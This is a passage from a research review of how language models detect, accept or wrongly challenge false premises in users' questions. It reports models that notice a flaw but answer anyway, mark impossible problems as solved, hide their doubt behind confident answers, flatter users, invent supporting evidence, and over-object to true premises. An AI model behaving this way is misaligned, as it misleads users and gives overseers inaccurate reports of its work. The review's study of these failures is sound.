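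The direct question also gives poor values of p. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen gave "no false premise" an average probability of 93% when the premise was true and 84% when it was false, so its p averaged 7% and 16%, even though half the premises in the sample were false. If it flagged only premises with p above 50%, it would miss most of the false ones. Rescaling could correct the level of the scores, but the scores for true and false premises would still overlap.

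The internal readings are clearly better, and wording doesn't explain all of their advantage. A probe trained on SelfAware still scored 0.65 to 0.70 on the Reddit questions, although the two sets have little in common. Wagner also tried that probe on a mix of questions about invented and real countries, and it scored 0.76 on the one model tested.

On the invented countries, ordinary answer confidence did even better, at 0.90, because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names. Answer confidence seems to fail when everything in the question is familiar and only the claim is wrong. In the bridge question, an unfamiliar town might well lower the model's confidence, but it would do so just as much if the closure were real.

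### What a score of about 0.7 can decide

Wagner also tried using the probe as a gate, with a threshold meant to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions. On new questions, it let through only 7% to 9% of those with false premises but, depending on the model, also only 9% to 27% of those with sound premises.

The decision rule shows why a signal of this quality has so little influence. Suppose the scores of true and false premises follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.71, and the model converts each score into the correct p. The table shows how often the model would flag a premise under these assumptions.

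| Case | Base rate | Threshold | False premises flagged | True premises flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, equal costs | 5% | 0.50 | 0.04% | almost none |
| Bridge, equal costs | 25% | 0.50 | 16% | 4% |
| Tablets, a miss 99 times as bad | 5% | 0.01 | 99% | 96% |

At a 5% base rate, the score is almost never high enough to justify flagging the premise about the bridge or low enough to justify staying silent about the tablets. The base rate and the consequences of each kind of error therefore largely determine both decisions before the model considers the particular premise. Changing either decision requires stronger evidence than a general-purpose score, such as a clear memory of a warning about those two medicines or a source the model can look up.

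A suspected premise may be even harder than the ones in Wagner's test. Another user could point out what was false in the Reddit premises, so somebody knew the truth and had often written it down elsewhere. If the training data contain no record of the 1911 closure, a probe could detect only that such closures are unusual.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model's hidden state must carry information about whether it will refuse, because the model makes that decision. The model "need not represent" whether its answer is correct, since that depends on the world. In the small models tested, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most over predictions from the prompt and question type alone.

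Even where probes work, they may add less than their scores suggest. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined all the information they could get without access to the model's internals: the prompt, the text of the answer, token scores and the agreement among repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.039 on one cybersecurity task and about 0.004 on another, where models had to recall official reference codes and sometimes made them up. On that second task, the codes in one of the two models' answers were enough to reach 0.98, so there was little room for hidden states to improve the result.

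Those two studies were about detecting wrong answers, not false premises, so they don't overturn Wagner's result. But they suggest a comparison missing from Wagner's work, which compared the probe with each outside signal separately. A classifier that combined the direct question, P(IK) and the wording might close some of the gap with the probe, and a developer could use it without access to the model's internals.

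### Recognising a flaw and acting on it

A model may also identify a flaw in a question when asked about it, but otherwise answer as if nothing were wrong. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected flawed science questions from about 100 students and gave 1,000 of them to four models. They asked each question on its own, then with an instruction to state any problem that prevented an answer, and finally as a direct request to say whether the question had such a problem. The table shows how often each model recognised the flaw.

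| Model | Asked plainly | Told to state problems | Asked whether it was flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

A student stated that quenching is the same as tempering and then asked how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the error. When asked whether the same question was flawed, it replied that quenching and tempering are different processes.

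The gap is real, but the right-hand column overstates what the models can recognise. Every question in the test was flawed, so a model that always said "yes, it has a problem" would have scored 100%. When Wagner asked models directly about both sound and unsound questions, they never scored above 0.67. Part of the difference may come from size, since Wagner's models were all much smaller than these four.

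The kinds of flaw differ too. In the full collection of about 15,800 questions, only 12% of the errors were incorrect information. The rest were contradictions, missing information and nonsense, which a careful reader can often find in the question itself, but the bridge question contains none of these.

A model may also check for one kind of flaw and overlook another. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that had to calculate a total in dollars for a problem that included no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the total couldn't be determined. When the question instead began by stating that Jones sold the items for $3 each, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42 without commenting on the invented price.

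In conversation, taking a user's word for a price is usually sensible. In the same study, models working from a passage sometimes attributed the invented figure to the passage itself, which is harder to excuse. This kind of check tends to miss a suspected premise because the premise supplies exactly what the answer needs. If the model treats the bridge closure as true, for example, the question has no missing information for the check to find.

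Sometimes a model identifies a flaw and then ignores it. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested five models on causal reasoning problems with traps, such as a hidden common cause. The models named the trap 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they named it and then gave an answer that ignored it. Llama 3.3 70B named 91% of the traps, but only 42% of its replies both named the trap and reached a suitable answer.

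*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found 12 cases in which models failed to reject an impossible problem. In 11 of them, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still reported the original problem as "solved". A person reading the whole reply would learn about the flaw and might even prefer this to a refusal, but a program that reads only the status would miss the flaw.

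Researchers have suspected for some years that models have information about bad questions but don't use it when answering. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues found that models answered unanswerable questions confidently even though their hidden states distinguished those questions from answerable ones. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues studied false-premise questions and traced some wrong answers to a small set of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They called these "false premise heads" and reported that restraining about 1% of a model's heads made the model noticeably more accurate. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

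*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested 11 open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. Before a model had written anything, a single direction in its hidden state separated these problems from solvable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939, but the models often answered them anyway.

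Du and Hu compared that direction with the one that mediates a model's refusal of harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The model represents the problem as impossible, but this does little to trigger its trained refusal behavior. The two directions were already separate before the models learned to follow instructions.

Strengthening the unused signal can change a model's behaviour. When Du and Hu added the impossibility direction to Mistral 7B's activations, the model began treating some solvable problems as invalid. Subtracting it made the model answer some impossible problems it had previously questioned. Both effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of a random direction. Results for three other models were less consistent.

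This evidence covers impossibility that follows from fixed rules, such as an undefined cotangent, which a model can work out from the rules of mathematics. Du and Hu's method had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.90 on a collection of false-premise questions. They did not test whether strengthening the signal would make models question those premises.

Training can narrow the gap. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 72B on its own diagnoses and answers, teaching it to decide first whether to diagnose a question or answer it. It then recognised 67.8% of flaws in plainly asked questions, up from 10.8%, and its score on a hard science exam hardly changed. A related model trained on GPT's outputs diagnosed about 13% of the questions on a standard test of causal judgement instead of answering them, even though the questions were sound.

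Getting a model to act more consistently on its suspicions about a premise, though, helps only to the extent that those suspicions are accurate. When Wagner told two of the small models to point out false assumptions, they also disputed a great many sound premises.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Predictions from the hidden state of whether an answer would be right scored about 0.6 in the two smallest models and between 0.80 and 0.88 in the three largest. But the direct question about the premise scored almost the same on the 2-billion-parameter model (0.66) as on the 14-billion-parameter one (0.67). Wagner makes no claim about much larger models, and five models from three families are too few to show what happens at that scale.

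Larger models also know more, so they can refute many premises that a small model could only suspect. That alone would raise their scores on the Reddit questions, even if they were no better at judging the premises that remain in doubt. There will always be some of these, such as claims about obscure bridges.

Calibration tests published between September and November 2026 cover much more capable models, but they measure confidence in answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers at 90% or more. In the easier of two conditions, those ratings averaged 98.5%, and 83% of the answers were right. In the harder condition, where the relevant evidence was buried, four of the five answers it rated between 60% and 89% were wrong. The lower ratings were useful warnings, but another 22 wrong answers were rated at 90% or more. Anthropic's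 Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely in the same test.

A more capable model isn't always better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same 300 questions correctly than an open model with 32 billion parameters, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely, with a calibration error of 0.248 against the open model's 0.125.

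A model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still usefully rank which problems it is more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts ranked its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.714. That is respectable because the set already excluded every problem the model thought it would probably fail on, and ranking is harder when all the forecasts are high.

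Anthropic said in July 2026 that it had found a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Asking the model to check for doubt isn't enough in those cases, because it already has the doubt and its answer hides it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is about the same, which looks more like a lower threshold for answering than a better sense of when it is right.

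Of these recent tests, the one in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) is the closest to the problem of premises. GPT-5 pointed out 36% of the false premises planted in 100 questions about the news. The test counted only the doubts that GPT-5 expressed, so it doesn't show which of the other premises the model failed to recognise and which it recognised but did not challenge. To find this out for a current model, a developer would have to repeat Wagner's comparison on it, including questions without false premises and using topics as obscure as the ones users ask about.

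## Silent acceptance: how often models go along with false premises, and why

A model that silently accepts a false premise may not have doubted it, or may have doubted it without saying so. The user gets the same answer either way, so researchers can measure silent acceptance from the replies alone. They write questions around claims they know to be false and record how often the reply leaves the claim unchallenged. Published rates range from under 10% to over 90%. Much of this spread comes from how researchers worded and selected their questions, so the rates mean little without those details.

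### The first test collections

When Yu and colleagues published their Reddit questions in 2022, they also tested whether a program could pick out the ones with a false presupposition. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to both kinds of question, and random guessing scored 48 out of 100. A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 67. Giving it Wikipedia passages too did not help, and in 86% of the false presuppositions it missed, the search had failed to find suitable evidence. A classifier scored 76 when it was given each question's most upvoted comment, which contained the correction if there was one. People searching the web without that comment scored 71, partly because it was often unclear what the person asking had assumed.

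Yu and colleagues also tried GPT-3 on a few questions. One was how anything can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction to balance it out. GPT-3's answers discussed Newton's law, but none explained that the two forces act on different objects, the point the questioner had misunderstood.

Two more collections followed in 2023. Kim and colleagues built (QA)² around frequent search queries, and Hu and colleagues filled FalseQA with false-premise questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) cites all three as evidence that even models trained to identify and refute false presuppositions did so unreliably.

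### One claim, five ways of asking

Sathyanathan and colleagues asked whether newer models do better because they reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering. They collected about 13,000 claims whose truth others had already assessed. Most came from a game in which players tried to fool each other with statements they wrote about Wikipedia articles, and the rest concerned health and science.

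Each claim appears in five requests. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, when it is west. In the neutral request, the user asks the model to verify the claim. In the mild version, the user has heard that it is true and wants to know more. In the firm version, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. In the fourth, the user asks for help with an article confirming the claim, and in the fifth, the user orders the model to write a report confirming it.

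Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. It matched human judges well, though less well on neutral replies. The table shows how often each model, with reasoning on, failed to reject a false claim.

| Model | Neutral | Mild | Firm | Writing request | Writing demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21.2% | 31.3% | 36.6% | 49.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% |
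| Qwen 3 8B | 20.0% | 28.6% | 30.5% | 40.2% | 44.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 21.1% | 29.5% | 32.1% | 38.7% | 47.1% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 20.8% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 38.6% | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 31.9% | 39.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.8% | 23.6% | 29.7% | 41.2% | 26.3% |

Sathyanathan and colleagues lead with averages of 26% to 42%, but these don't describe any particular kind of user. They include the neutral request, which has no premise to accept, and the writing demand, which a model might treat as an order for a persuasive essay. The mild version is probably closest to how people ask questions, and with it, models failed to reject 21% to 31% of false claims. Some of those replies were neutral and did not endorse the claim.

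Reasoning helped a little, raising accuracy across true and false claims together by 2 to 11 percentage points. On the writing demand, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 54.7% of false claims without reasoning and 41.2% with it. But reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse on the writing request, where its failures rose from 26.4% to 31.9%. Reasoning also made neutral replies rarer, so a model's wrong answers were more often firm ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in January 2026 and the other commercial models in December 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since.

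To see how reasoning could lead a model to agree with a false claim, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures by GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty, but the reply supported the false claim. Usually the model made a small factual error while gathering support, then built on it in later steps. In 43% of the failures, the model picked out facts that supported the claim and dropped or misstated those that counted against it. In about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing.

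A model asked the bridge question would be doing the same thing if it noted in its reasoning that it recalls no closure, then told the user about the county's finances. The 57% is hard to interpret on its own because Sathyanathan and colleagues read only failures. Uncertainty may be just as common in reasoning that ends with the model rejecting the claim.

### Why miss rates vary so much

One reason is that some false premises are much easier to believe than others. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 German prompts that each placed a party leader at a rival party's conference. In one, they asked whether the right-wing AfD resented its co-leader Tino Chrupalla's language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama 3 8B answered that it did and that some members had criticised the course as cooperation with a party they reject.

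GPT-4o accepted 10% of these premises, rejected 84%, and gave vague replies to the rest. Llama accepted 50% and rejected 16%, while Mistral 7B accepted 92% and rejected 2%. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the premises in which the leader did something ordinary at a conference, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of those in which the leader did something unlikely, such as singing karaoke. It also accepted more premises when the two parties were politically close. A two-year bridge closure is more like the speech than the karaoke, so a low acceptance rate on absurd premises is weak evidence of how a model would handle the closure.

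Models of similar size can also behave very differently. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the on-device language model that Apple makes available to other companies' apps. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. It invented an answer and rated its confidence at 80% or more in 69.1% of cases, compared with 7% to 26% for three open models of similar size.

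Apple's model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions that Pandey and colleagues used for comparison, but a model that questions almost nothing will have a low false-alarm rate whether or not it can recognise a false premise. Part of the gap between models may also come from how they ran, since Apple's model had to fit its answers to a fixed structure, while the others ran on an outside company's servers without that restriction.

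Researchers can also raise the miss rate by selecting questions that models get wrong. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from 994 common myths about cancer and had models write patients' questions that assumed the myths were true. They kept only questions where GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to correct the myth. Cancer specialists then approved 585 of these.

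On this set, GPT-5 fully corrected 42.1% of the false presuppositions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 40.0% and GPT-4o 5.8%. Newer models still fail on many of the questions that older ones failed. However, the set leaves out the questions that the earlier models handled well, and the score counts only full corrections, so the results don't mean that GPT-5 misses 58% of patients' false premises.

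Even a representative miss rate would not tell a developer how many users a model misleads, since that depends on the base rate too.

### How much is lack of knowledge?

Anthropic put its test of false-premise questions under "Honesty" in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists false premises separately from factual hallucinations. The honesty label suits a model that goes along with a premise it has good reason to think is false. A model that simply doesn't know has a different problem, because looking the premise up would help it, while the first model already has the information it needs.

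If ignorance were the only cause, the wording of a request would make no difference. A model that didn't know where the Sphinx was would do no better when asked neutrally. The neutral column of the table therefore gives a rough ceiling on how many failures come from ignorance. If every claim a model fails to reject in the neutral version also gets past it in the others, ignorance could account for 68% to 77% of failures in the mild version, depending on the model, where the user mentions the claim in passing. It could account for only 30% to 57% on the writing demand, where the user insists on the claim.

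Medical studies also suggest that models often accept false premises for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Zhu and colleagues tested MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model play medical staff discussing a case. MDAgents raised GPT-4o's score on a set of medical exam questions from 70% to 89%, but the share of cancer myths it corrected fell from 12% to 2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that role-play encourages the copies to continue from the patient's assumptions instead of examining them.

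Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information to challenge them. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara and colleagues (2026) compared models' and clinicians' answers to real health questions. The models often answered questions that needed redirecting, even when they had detected the problem with the premise. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicated that a problem had no solution, but their answers did not mention it.

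In the most direct test of silent acceptance, Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, repeated trivia questions that a model had answered correctly, adding a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven of eight models switched to the wrong answer on 45% to 88% of the questions. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no such increase in wrong answers.

Some of that switching may be reasonable. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer should reconsider when a reliable source disagrees, and the models could not have known that the experimenters had made the source wrong. But Kumar and Chopra also changed open models' answers without giving them any new evidence. They found a direction in each model's hidden state that tracked endorsement by a source, and added it while the model answered questions with no source attached. In four of five models, this turned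 right answers into wrong ones far more often than the comparison conditions did, with a rate of 59% in the most affected model.

### Training to agree and training to answer

The usual explanation for the remaining misses is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that a presupposition shows the model what the user believes, and that the model then treats agreement as the goal. Their results for true claims fit this explanation. From the neutral version to the writing demand, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with true claims rose from 80% to 91%, while its rejection of false claims fell from 84% to 59%. The stronger wording made it agree more whether or not the claim was true.

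*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on why models go along with false premises. It uses more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have false premises, while others lack necessary details or have no known answer. A model gets credit for "abstaining" if it expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat or points out the problem, such as a false premise.

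They then compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after each stage of training. The first stage taught the model to imitate example answers, and the second taught it to favour the better-liked of two replies. Both stages made it abstain more on most kinds of question, although the first made it worse at noticing missing details. The third stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and the model then abstained less.

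This counts against the idea that models accept false premises mainly because developers trained them on people's preferences. If that were the main cause, the problem should have arisen in the second stage. The evidence points to training that rewards only definite answers, as ordinary benchmarks also do. But the evidence comes from one family of models and combines several kinds of question, so it doesn't rule out sycophancy as a cause of silent acceptance in particular.

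Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing details. Letting one of them reason longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but didn't make it abstain more. Making models larger had almost no effect on abstention either.

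This result can be reconciled with Sathyanathan and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped, because the two studies used different models and asked for different kinds of reply. A more decisive model can more often give a definite correction, such as "No, the Sphinx is on the west side," but it is also less likely to say "I can't tell whether that's true." OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fits this pattern, as it did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions in *AbstentionBench*, though not in general. A model that only suspects a premise is false needs the second kind of reply, and training for reasoning seems to have made it rarer in the models tested.

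Agreeing with a user is also partly separate from trusting a source. Kumar and Chopra compared the "verified source" note with one in which the user claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The source had the larger effect in most of the models. They then removed the direction linked to each kind of endorsement from Qwen 3.5's hidden state. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with the mistaken user by 42 percentage points and with the mistaken source by only 11. Removing the source direction lowered agreement with the user by 17 points and with the source by 70.

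Two other models showed the same pattern, but in a fourth the effects could not be separated. Training a model not to flatter users could therefore produce one that questions "I'm sure these tablets don't interact" but accepts "the leaflet says these tablets don't interact". The leaflet does deserve more trust than the user's own certainty, but the user may have misread it or have a leaflet for a different medicine.

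### Are models just being cooperative?

Models may also have learned accommodation from human text. If so, they should go along with plausible premises more readily than implausible ones, as people do and as GPT-4o did in the tests by Sieker and colleagues. But models that simply lacked knowledge would do the same, because plausible falsehoods are harder to recognise.

To separate the two, researchers would need to keep the claim the same and change only whether the user asks about it, states it or presupposes it. Sathyanathan and colleagues came close, but their stronger versions also cite supposed evidence or ask for a different kind of text. Most of these versions also state the claim outright, as in the tablets question, so they provide less evidence about premises that a question presupposes, like the bridge closure. Sieker and colleagues varied the grammar by adding a negation or a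 word such as "possibly". This made no clear difference to GPT-4o, but Llama rejected 21% of premises in plain questions and only 9% in questions with a word like "possibly". Every version presupposed the claim, so this comparison doesn't isolate accommodation either.

There is also little human data to compare the models with. Sieker and colleagues chose premises that they expected people to reject, but they didn't test any people, and they point out that nobody had comprehensively studied how humans reply to false presuppositions. If their expectation is right, Mistral's 92% goes well beyond ordinary cooperativeness. But experiments suggest that people process presupposed information faster and less critically than asserted information, so they would probably miss some of the premises too.

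So far, there is reasonably direct evidence that models accept false premises because they lack knowledge and because they tend to agree or to give a definite answer. Accommodation describes much of the behaviour well, but these studies don't show that it is a separate cause.

### What a miss costs the user

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a 70-year-old woman with advanced lymphoma had heard from her companions that she would get no treatment because of the cancer's stage. Her child asked a model what to expect, and it replied sympathetically and described palliative and hospice care. Some advanced lymphomas are curable, so the model should have told the family that the companions might be wrong and that it was important to ask a doctor.

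The user in this case is worse off than if the model had said nothing, because a detailed and apparently well-informed answer now seems to confirm a claim they heard from friends. If the rest of the answer is good, and earlier answers were too, the user has little reason to distrust the part that repeats their mistake. GPT-4 Turbo's answers, for example, averaged 4.13 out of 5 when three cancer specialists rated replies to 25 real patients' questions without knowing who had written them. The medical social workers who had originally replied averaged 3.20.

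Users also can't reliably tell from an answer's tone that it is wrong. Pandey and colleagues compared about 3,000 confident answers from Apple's model, some right and some wrong, on 15 features a user could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier using all 15 separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.55. Most of the errors were on ordinary factual questions rather than false premises, but the result suggests that an answer that accepts a false premise would look much like a good one.

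A false premise that the model misses can also mislead people other than the user. If a user asks for an article confirming a false claim, the article may contain invented evidence and reach readers who never saw the request. The bridge question is usually less serious, but the model's explanation of a closure that never happened could end up on the memorial plaque.

Little is known about how often such harm occurs. Zhu and colleagues plausibly warn that patients might delay or give up effective treatment, but their study involved no patients, so it couldn't measure this. M, which represents how bad a miss is in the decision rule, is therefore still a judgement, even in the field where researchers have studied misses most closely.

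### From false premises to suspected ones

Most of these tests use premises that someone has already shown to be false. A suspected premise may be true, so accepting it silently isn't always a mistake, and the miss rate doesn't measure how often a model handles suspected premises badly. For suspected premises that are false, the miss rate is probably higher than in these tests, because such premises tend to be plausible and the model has less information to use against them.

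The "mixed" claims in Sathyanathan and colleagues' test come a little closer to suspected premises, because both call for a reply somewhere between yes and no. They still differ, because a well-informed model could explain which parts of a mixed claim are right. Mixed claims are neither simply true nor simply false, so only a neutral reply counted as correct. With reasoning on, the six models gave one in 4% to 18% of cases. GPT-OSS 20B's rate of neutral replies fell from 26% without reasoning to 8% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 19% to 5%, while the two Qwen models improved by about two points from a very low start.

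Some of the questions Pandey and colleagues used are about things that don't exist. These resemble the bridge question in another way, because the model has no record of what the user describes. A model could do well on them by rejecting anything it doesn't remember, but that would be a poor rule for the bridge question.

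## False alarms: what happens when models are told to be suspicious

Models told to look out for false assumptions object to far more false premises instead of silently accepting them, but they also object to many true ones. Because most premises in ordinary use are true, most of the objections can turn out to be wrong.

### Telling a model to challenge premises

Wagner tried this remedy on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from Explain Like I'm Five. Each model received 120 questions with a false premise and 120 with sound premises. Before running the test, Wagner wrote down the hypotheses and the results that would count as failure.

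One prompt contained only a request for an answer. The other also included an instruction that, if the question contained a false assumption, the model should briefly point out what was wrong with it "instead of answering". A program then counted the replies that explicitly denied a premise.

With the plain prompt, neither model contested any premise. With the added instruction, Llama contested 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Qwen contested 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections did not help distinguish between them.

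Some of the objections were false. In reply to one sound question, Llama wrote that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although Neosporin is an antibiotic ointment. Wagner concludes that the instruction made the models more likely to object but no better at telling false premises from true ones.

The design of the test may have inflated the number of false alarms. The models could only answer or deny, so a model that assigned a 30% chance to a premise being false could not express that. Moon's experiments with "I abstain" also suggest that models use a reply more often because the prompt mentions it. The labels in this collection are sometimes ambiguous, so a few objections to premises labelled "sound" may have been fair. But none of this explains Qwen's result, because even with only two options, a model that could recognise false premises would have denied them more often than true ones.

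Other models may raise fewer false alarms, but the evidence is limited. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) includes a test in which models checked 15 correct database queries for defects. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reported a defect in seven of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five, o1-preview in one and o3-mini in none. With so few queries, the differences were not statistically significant. A careful reader can also check a query by working through it, which isn't possible with a claim about a bridge in 1911.

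### Choosing which questions to challenge

Wagner then gave the instruction only for questions that looked suspicious. A linear probe of the model's internal state scored each question, and Wagner added the instruction to the prompt for the 35% with the worst scores. For comparison, Wagner also added it for a random 35% of questions.

| Questions that received the instruction | Llama: false premises contested | Llama: sound premises contested | Qwen: false premises contested | Qwen: sound premises contested |
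|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The random version shows the effect of giving the model the instruction less often. Llama contested 26% of false premises, which is 35% of 74%, and its false alarms fell in the same proportion. Using the probe to decide when to give the instruction led Llama to contest more false premises and fewer sound ones than in the random version.

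*Precision* is the share of objections that target a false premise. The probe raised Llama's precision from 56% to 75% and Qwen's from 49% to 72%, but both models also missed more false premises. The share that Llama left unchallenged rose from 26% to 58%. The sample had only 120 questions of each kind, so any of these percentages could be off by several points.

A model can correctly object to a false premise and still give the wrong correction. Wagner compared the objections with the corrections in the collection, using a program that checks whether one text supports another. The program confirmed 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises. Some of the rest gave confident but wrong corrections, and some were probably right but worded in a way the program didn't recognise. A model that correctly doubts the two-year closure could still mislead the user by stating that the bridge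 reopened within a month.

### Most premises are true

Half of Wagner's questions had a false premise, which is far more than a chatbot is likely to get from users. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions from real chats and estimated that about 13% had a false premise.

At that base rate, 1,000 questions would include 130 with a false premise and 870 without. If Llama received the instruction every time and objected as often as it did in Wagner's test, it would contest 96 false premises and 496 true ones, so only about 16% of its objections would be right. If it received the instruction only on the questions the probe selected, it would contest 55 false premises and 122 true ones, and about 31% of its objections would be right.

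The same calculation for other base rates gives these levels of precision:

| Base rate | Llama, all questions | Llama, chosen by probe | Qwen, all questions | Qwen, chosen by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (real chats) | 16% | 31% | 13% | 28% |
| 21% (a 2021 dataset by Kim and colleagues) | 26% | 44% | 21% | 41% |
| 25% (Explain Like I'm Five) | 30% | 50% | 25% | 46% |
| 50% (Wagner's sample) | 56% | 75% | 49% | 72% |

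These figures are only illustrative because they combine rates from different samples. The models' error rates come from Reddit questions. Llama might object less often to everyday requests, which would make its precision in ordinary chats higher. The 13% is also based on only 100 questions, so from sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

Still, the models would have to improve a great deal for most of their objections to be right. If 13% of premises are false and Llama catches 74% of those, at least half its objections will be right only if it contests no more than 11% of true premises. In Wagner's test, it contested 57% of them.

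Low precision can be acceptable if misses do enough harm. Suppose each correct objection prevents the whole harm of a miss, M, and each denial of a true premise does harm F. At the 13% base rate, if M is more than about 2.2 times F, giving Llama the instruction only for the questions the probe selects is better than never giving it. Giving it for every question is better still only if M is more than about 9 times F.

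When the two errors are about equally bad, as in the bridge question, a developer would do better to leave the instruction out. For the tablets, where M is 99 times F, challenging every premise comes out better in the calculation. But a model that thinks the tablets probably don't interact shouldn't tell the user that they do, so it needs an instruction that lets it raise a doubt without denying the premise.

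### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

A model can also deny a true premise without being told to be suspicious. Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Shortly before 9 am in New York, WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him, as reported in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Like the bridge question, this question presupposes the event it asks about.

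ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said that Maduro was still in power. It suggested that the user's supposed confusion might come from sensational headlines, social media misinformation, or mistaking sanctions and criminal charges for military action. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

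The other two chatbots answered correctly. Google's Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Anthropic's Claude first said it had no information about a capture and that none had happened as of January 2025, its stated knowledge cutoff. It then searched the web and summarised the morning's news.

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the training data for ChatGPT 5.1 ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center argued that the problem was inconsistency about when to search. It called this a product defect because these companies advertise that their chatbots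 can find current information.

The Tow Center's argument is convincing, although OpenAI may have changed something else in the meantime. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED did and said OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem. But Claude's training data also ended months before the capture, and Claude answered correctly because it searched.

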